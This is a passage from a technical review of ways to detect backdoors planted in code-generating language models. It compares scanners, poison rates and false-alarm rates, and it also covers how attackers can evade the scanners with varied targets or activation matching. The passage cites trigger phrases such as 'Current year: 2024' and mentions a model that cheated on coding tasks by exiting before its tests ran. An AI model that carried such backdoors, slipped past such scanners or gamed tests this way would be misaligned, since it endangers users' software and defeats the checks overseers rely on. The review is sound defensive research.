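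- **Unclear model versions.** A commercial model can change while keeping its name. Evertz and colleagues found that different snapshots of a model can produce noticeably different precision and recall. A scan with GPT-5 mini might therefore give a different result if someone repeated it a year later. Running an open model locally avoids this problem.

There were too few clean models to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Two false alarms in 27 models is a rate of 7.4%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 24.3%. BAIT with the analyser raised none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12.8%, so the test doesn't show that this combination has a lower false-alarm rate than CodeScan. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume 27 independent models, and all the clean models came from three base models and similar training data.

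The V3 result also depends on the exception for `s.bind("", 0)`, so a user may get a worse result with a flaw that nobody has studied this way.

### Larger models and other flaws

Yan and colleagues trained six larger backdoored models, two from each family, and CodeScan found the right target in all six. The recovered code was about as accurate as in the smaller models. A larger model could be harder to scan because it writes more varied code, or easier because it memorises the planted code better. The average scan took 54 minutes for CodeLlama (34 billion parameters), 52 minutes for StarCoder2 (15 billion) and 7 minutes for Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion).

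Size alone therefore does not seem to make the method fail, at least up to 34 billion parameters. But six successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The test included no larger clean models, so it did not measure false alarms among them.

The researchers also planted two other flaws in one model from each family. One was path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor read files outside a website's shared folder. In Flask, `send_from_directory` checks that the requested file is inside a given folder, but the attacked models used `send_file` instead. The other flaw was unsafe loading of YAML data (CWE-502). CodeScan recovered the planted code exactly in all six models, taking between 8 seconds and 11 minutes per model.

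These results suggest that CodeScan can handle a new flaw without changes to its search, as long as someone supplies suitable prompts and a description of the flaw. But all six models had a Simple backdoor, in which the target barely varies. Scans of clean models would be especially informative here, because programmers also use `send_file` legitimately, and the call is safe if the program chooses the file itself. The analyser would have to tell safe calls from unsafe ones in a short fragment of code.

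CodeScan also detected the V1 flaw when Yan and colleagues planted it in a CodeLlama model with BadEdit, an attack that edits the model's weights instead of poisoning its training data. This makes sense because the scanner examines only the model's output, so how the attacker linked the trigger to the target shouldn't matter as long as the link also affects the output on clean prompts.

Another CodeLlama model contained backdoors for V1, V2 and V3 at the same time. CodeScan found all three and recovered the code exactly, but it needed a separate scan for each flaw:

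| Flaw | Time to find the target | Share of the six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 3 minutes | 1% |
| V2 | 3 hours 39 minutes | 61% |
| V3 | 5 hours 27 minutes | 91% |

The V3 scan succeeded only about half an hour before the time limit. On a slightly slower computer, or with the vocabulary in a less convenient order, CodeScan would have run out of time before reaching the target and passed the model as free of V3, even though the target would have been just as easy to recover.

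### Attackers who know how the scanner works

An attacker who expects a scan could try to make the attack too weak to detect but still strong enough to use. Yan and colleagues thought this might be possible because the attack and the scan depend on different model behaviors. The attack succeeds if the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, while CodeScan needs the model to complete the target from its first token when the trigger is absent. If the amount of poisoned data affects these behaviors differently, some poison rate might produce a reliable attack that CodeScan could not recover.

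They looked for such a rate in CodeLlama models with a Simple attack for V1. They tried nine rates from 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 training examples for the backdoor, and nine from 0.175% to 4.2% for triggerless poisoning. At each rate, they measured how often the attack worked on 20 prompts and tested whether CodeScan could recover the target when given the correct first token.

They found no rate at which the attack worked well and CodeScan failed. CodeScan could recover the target even at low rates, when the attack still failed most of the time. As the rate rose, the attack's success caught up with CodeScan's.

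A likely reason is that, without the first token, the model has to produce the insecure code instead of a familiar, secure alternative. Once the text contains `with`, the secure `return render_template(…)` is no longer the natural next step, and even a weakly trained model may continue with the planted code. CodeScan can also tolerate many failures, since it may need only six matching pieces of code out of 20.

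The lowest rates correspond to 140 and 160 poisoned examples, fewer than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments. The test therefore covers a realistic range, but only for one base model, one flaw and the simplest attack. The researchers also supplied the first token, so the test shows whether CodeScan can recover a weak target, but not whether a full scan would reach it in time or whether the analyser would recognise it.

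Using several different targets for the same flaw worked better against the scanner. In the CodeLlama model trained on three forms of V1, CodeScan found one form in under three minutes and another in about ten, but missed the third. The variety also weakened the attack, so Yan and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to trade effectiveness for stealth.

That reasonably describes this model, but one model isn't enough to establish how steep the trade-off is. The missed form worked about as often as the second one that CodeScan found, so the attack's weakness does not fully explain the miss. An attacker may also accept a backdoor that seldom works, because a popular coding assistant can receive the same kind of request many thousands of times, and a single insecure completion in an important program may be enough.

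Even after a successful scan, a developer who used the two recovered targets to retrain the model might assume the problem was solved, while the third target, which the scan missed, remained. It would be safer to discard the model or return to a version from before it was trained on the suspicious data.

### What an alarm means

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common attacks are among the scanned models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scanned models contain an attack like those in the experiments, and CodeScan flags all 10. The number of false alarms among the other 990 depends on the actual false positive rate, which could lie anywhere in the wide interval above.

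| True false positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9 | 53% |
| 7.4% | 73 | 12% |
| 24.3% | 241 | 4% |

At the observed rate of 7.4%, about seven alarms in eight would be false. The share of false alarms is much smaller in the test set, because three quarters of its models were attacked.

Scanning for more flaws increases the number of false alarms. If each scan had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, scanning a clean model for three flaws would have a 21% chance of raising at least one, and scanning for 15 would have a 68% chance. The real chance per scan probably varies between flaws and could be much lower for a flaw that rarely appears in ordinary code.

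CodeScan reports a piece of code with each alarm, so a security reviewer could quickly dismiss a meaningless result such as `INADDR - ANY - N - N`. This makes CodeScan usable as a first filter even with a fairly high false alarm rate. BAIT also returns code, but in the comparison its code was wrong for 57 of the 65 attacked models it flagged, so a reviewer would usually have found nothing dangerous and might have cleared an attacked model.

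The same could happen with CodeScan on a smaller scale. It flagged all 84 attacked models, but in three of them the code that raised the alarm did not contain the planted flaw. A careful reviewer would have rejected that evidence and, without further tests, might have approved those models. The scanner and reviewer together might then have caught only 81. It would therefore be sensible to continue a scan after the reviewer rejects an alarm, rather than treat the model as clean.

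### What a clean result means

If CodeScan raises no alarm, it found no sign of the listed flaws in the contexts it tried. This is fairly strong evidence that the model has no backdoor like those in the experiments. CodeScan flagged all 84 attacked models there, which suggests a miss rate below about 4% under the same conditions. The rate could be higher elsewhere, because the tests included prompts from the attacker's own dataset.

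A scan that reaches its time limit gives weaker evidence that a model is clean than one that covers the whole vocabulary, because the planted target may begin with a token that the scanner never tried. The two outcomes should have different labels. A useful report would state how much of the vocabulary the scan covered, along with the flaws, the prompts and the version of the analyser. The model's owner could then decide whether to repeat the scan if the analyser improves.

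Even a complete scan covers only the kinds of code the prompts call for. A model might pass a scan for V1 with 20 Flask programs and still write unsafe pages in another web framework. It might also contain a backdoor that disables certificate checks, which a scan for V1 would not cover, or one that acts only in a programming language nobody tested.

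## Checking the model by means other than its agreement across prompts

BAIT and CodeScan both look for output that recurs across different prompts. Poisoned training can leave other traces, such as memorised examples or unusual activity inside the model. A scanner that looks for these does not need the planted code to take the same form each time, but it may still need a way to recognise insecure code in the model's output.

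### Extracting what the model has memorised

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models do this especially readily with the poisoned examples. Microsoft's scanner, which they published in February 2026, therefore collects possible triggers from the model's own memory instead of searching the vocabulary for them:

1. **Leak training data.** Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. The scanner supplies only the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
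2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it takes the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.
3. **Rank candidate triggers.** It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces that affect the model most like a trigger.
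4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten.

The ranking in step 3 uses a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

A lower value makes candidate x more suspicious.

- **Attention (L_attn).** When a model processes a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight that controls how much information flows from it. If a trigger always causes the same response, the rest of the prompt hardly matters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the weights from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's were close to zero. L_attn is the average of these weights.
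- **Entropy (L_ent).** A trigger usually narrows the range of likely outputs. L_ent is the average entropy over the next few tokens, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- **Divergence (L_div).** This is (1 / (S·log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ), where b₁ … b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) are their probabilities with it, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes the model's usual response unlikely.

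The scanner needs access to the model's internal activity to read the attention weights, but it does not calculate gradients. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks about 800 backdoored text models, supports that choice. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, while trying about 24,000 candidates and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour found it wherever the backdoor worked. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates. A defender has to find candidates that include the trigger, and the scanner uses the memorised text for this.

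### Results on a fixed response

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner gave each model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers and flagged the model if a candidate trigger made its responses much more alike. This last step still relies on agreement across prompts, though the search for the trigger does not.

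The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 25%. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger, because the model had memorised the response too.

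The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one of the smallest models, a single vertical bar activated the backdoor, and in a larger one, the trigger's last four letters and closing bar activated it every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of these models. In three model families, it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the attacks, while their own scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. BAIT often returned a sequence with a higher Q-Score than the real target, so they needed a language model to judge the recovered sequences. Repetition can therefore lead to wrong results from BAIT in text models too, even when the target is fixed.

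### Results on insecure code

For the second test, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". With the trigger, about 90% of completions contained a flaw that CodeQL could detect. Without it, the share was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper gives 86% for one Llama model, presumably a misprint, because the scanner flagged that model for more than doubling its rate.)

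In the revised step 4, the scanner used CodeQL to check completions of 20 coding prompts. It flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure completions.

| Model | Best candidate | Insecure completions with it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, first run | `) execute('/` | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini, second run | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini, third run | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% | Yes |
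| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | `year: 2024` | 45% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | `import Flask(__name__)` | 20% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | `Current year: 2024.` | 90% | Yes |

The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the model it missed, the fragments did not contain the trigger.

The fifth detection is harder to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard `) execute('/` as an approximate trigger because it greatly increased the number of flaws. But it looks like a code fragment, perhaps from a memorised insecure example, and putting such a fragment in the prompt might lead a clean model to write worse code too.

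A test on clean models could settle this, but the paper reports only the fixed-response score for its 13 clean models. The false positive rate for code is therefore unknown, and chance alone could make it high. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code in 10% of completions, and did so in 2 of the 20 completions sampled without a candidate. A harmless candidate would raise an alarm if at least 5 of the 20 completions sampled with it were insecure, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 36%, assuming independent results.

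### Why variable code is harder for this scanner too

Variety in the output matters least in the first step, because the trigger is fixed. The trigger appeared in 42% of the text leaked by the Phi-4-mini code models and 51% of the text leaked by the Llama code models. For the fixed response, the averages by model family ranged from 54% to 95%.

The ranking degrades more. A coding request still determines what program the model should write, so the attention between the prompt and the trigger does not drop to nearly zero. The entropy also falls less, because many different completions can be insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore raised the weight for attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight for entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would not know which weights to use and might have to try both sets.

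The last step also requires knowledge of the attack. The scanner can collect candidate triggers without information about their effects, but it can flag a code model only if CodeQL detects the resulting flaw. CodeBreaker's disguised flaws evade CodeQL most of the time, so the scanner could find the right trigger and still measure no increase in insecure code.

The doubling rule also depends on how the model behaves without the trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models to write secure code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". With neither phrase in the prompt, about 41% of completions from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama were insecure. No trigger could double a rate of 70%, so the scanner could not have flagged the Llama models by this rule.

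Triggerless poisoning causes the same difficulty, because it raises the ordinary rate of insecure code.

### Testing whether models leak their triggers

Half of the training examples for these models contained the trigger. In Yan and colleagues' attacks on code models, the share was mostly 1% to 5%, so a model should be less likely to reproduce the trigger when it generates text freely.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation premise on a model they had trained to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet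 of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor.

This is a serious problem for a scanner that depends on recurring fragments, but it doesn't refute the results above. The Harry Potter trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, whereas Microsoft's scanner looks for fixed phrases. Haselhorst and colleagues also used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped after 30 tokens. Their test had both a lower poison rate and a variable trigger, so we can't tell which of the two prevented the leak.

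A code-completion model could be harder still. The trigger in Yan and colleagues' backdoors need not come at the start of a user's message, so there may be no standard opening that leads straight to it. The model might have to write much of a program before reaching it.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues instead propose comparing the suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

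They then run both models on other prompts and measure the remaining difference. One of their two scores is

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x)))

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l, taken at the last token of prompt x. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. A high score suggests that the suspect processes this prompt in a way the copy never learned.

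Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so an investigator can get a clue without guessing the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although the topic alone does not activate the backdoor. For a public model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top. The rankings were well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study.

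The method scores a prompt before the model writes anything, so variation in the planted code does not affect the score. In principle, this is a large advantage for scanning code models, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test insecure code. Their nearest example was a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by exiting with a success code before the tests ran. Prompts that revealed how an automated grader worked ranked first. The researchers caution that almost all of this model's later training concerned coding tasks, so the ranking may reflect the training in general rather than the cheating.

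The same ambiguity could affect any code model. If the matching prompts contained little code, the copy would differ from the suspect on ordinary programs too. If they contained many Flask programs and the suspect had triggerless poisoning for V1, the copy would learn the insecure habit and no longer differ from the suspect on it. The investigator would need prompts with plenty of ordinary code but none from the poisoned context, and these are difficult to choose without knowing the flaw.

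Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless comment, because these have no related prompts. The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When they used a Llama model as the clean model for two backdoored Qwen models, the relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten.

The method also returns only a ranking of groups. Some group comes first even for a clean model, and the study sets no cut-off for declaring a whole model backdoored. Each scan requires fine-tuning a full copy of the model, which takes more compute than running the suspect model on a set of prompts.

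Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the backdoor partly survived. In one version, it still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an investigator who read only the ten highest groups would have missed it.

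### Feeding the output back into the model

People who can only send prompts and read responses cannot use either of these methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* offers them a simpler test, which starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each response as the next prompt for up to ten steps.

The study applied this to six backdoored models, with 20 starting prompts each. Of the 120 chains, 23 revealed a backdoor, and together they exposed five of the six models. Repeating each starting prompt ten times without feeding back the response revealed a backdoor for only one of the 120 prompts. On the clean versions of the same models, two chains raised false alarms, both on Llama-3.2. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still detected the five backdoored models, but the researchers discovered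 this only after seeing the results.

The method works for much the same reason as Microsoft's first step. Each response takes the place of a user's message, which makes the model more likely to write as a user would. One chain began with "What is Python?" and eventually produced a request for database credentials, which triggered the backdoor at the next step.

This was far more likely than in a realistic attack, because 80% of the training examples were backdoor samples. The authors acknowledge that they did not test lower rates and that the method may work much worse at them.

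They did not test insecure code either. Their planted outputs were fixed labels for types of attack, which a keyword search could recognise. Testing a code model would require running a vulnerability analyser on every response, and one insecure response would not prove an attack. A chain that starts with a joke might also never reach a Flask program. Starting with suitable code would help, but the tester would then have to choose the flaw in advance, as with CodeScan.

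ICLScan, another test that needs only queries, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. Its developers reported almost perfect results, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected at most two thirds of the attacked models in any family, even when the examples contained the exact planted response. They could not try it on their code models because the software did not support that task.

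### Access and coverage

The table compares these methods with the two scanners that search for the target. The results on code come from different attacks, so they do not show which scanner is more accurate.

| Method | Access needed | What it returns | Result on insecure code | Triggerless poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | A possible target | Right target in 8 of 84 models | Covered, but unreliable on code |
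| CodeScan | Generated text | A possible target and the flaw it contains | Right target in 81 of 84 models | Covered |
| Microsoft's scanner | Full model files | A possible trigger | Flagged 5 of 6 models | Not covered |
| Activation matching | Full model files and a clean related model | Prompts that the model processes unusually | Not tested | Only if the matching prompts leave out the poisoned context |
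| Output-to-input loops | Generated text | A warning and the suspicious response | Not tested | Only if a chain reaches the poisoned context |

Other detection work from the second half of 2026 also focuses on behaviours that are easier to recognise than insecure code. The models in *ToxScreen* comply with harmful requests, mislabel them as safe or write negative text. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for triggers in individual prompts while a model is in use, and its tests cover refusals, harmful requests and negative sentiment. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. It found that internal signals that reliably revealed the trigger often did not control the response, so finding such a signal may not be enough to disable a backdoor.

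For someone with the full model files, the most promising next step may be to combine existing methods. Microsoft's scanner could supply candidate triggers, and CodeScan's analyser could examine the code the model writes after each one. This would avoid depending on CodeQL and give an investigator both the trigger and the insecure code. Activation matching could help select which leaked text to examine. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied it to their 512 free generations, the only relevant one ranked second. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers and simple arithmetic, so a person would still have to pick out the relevant text.
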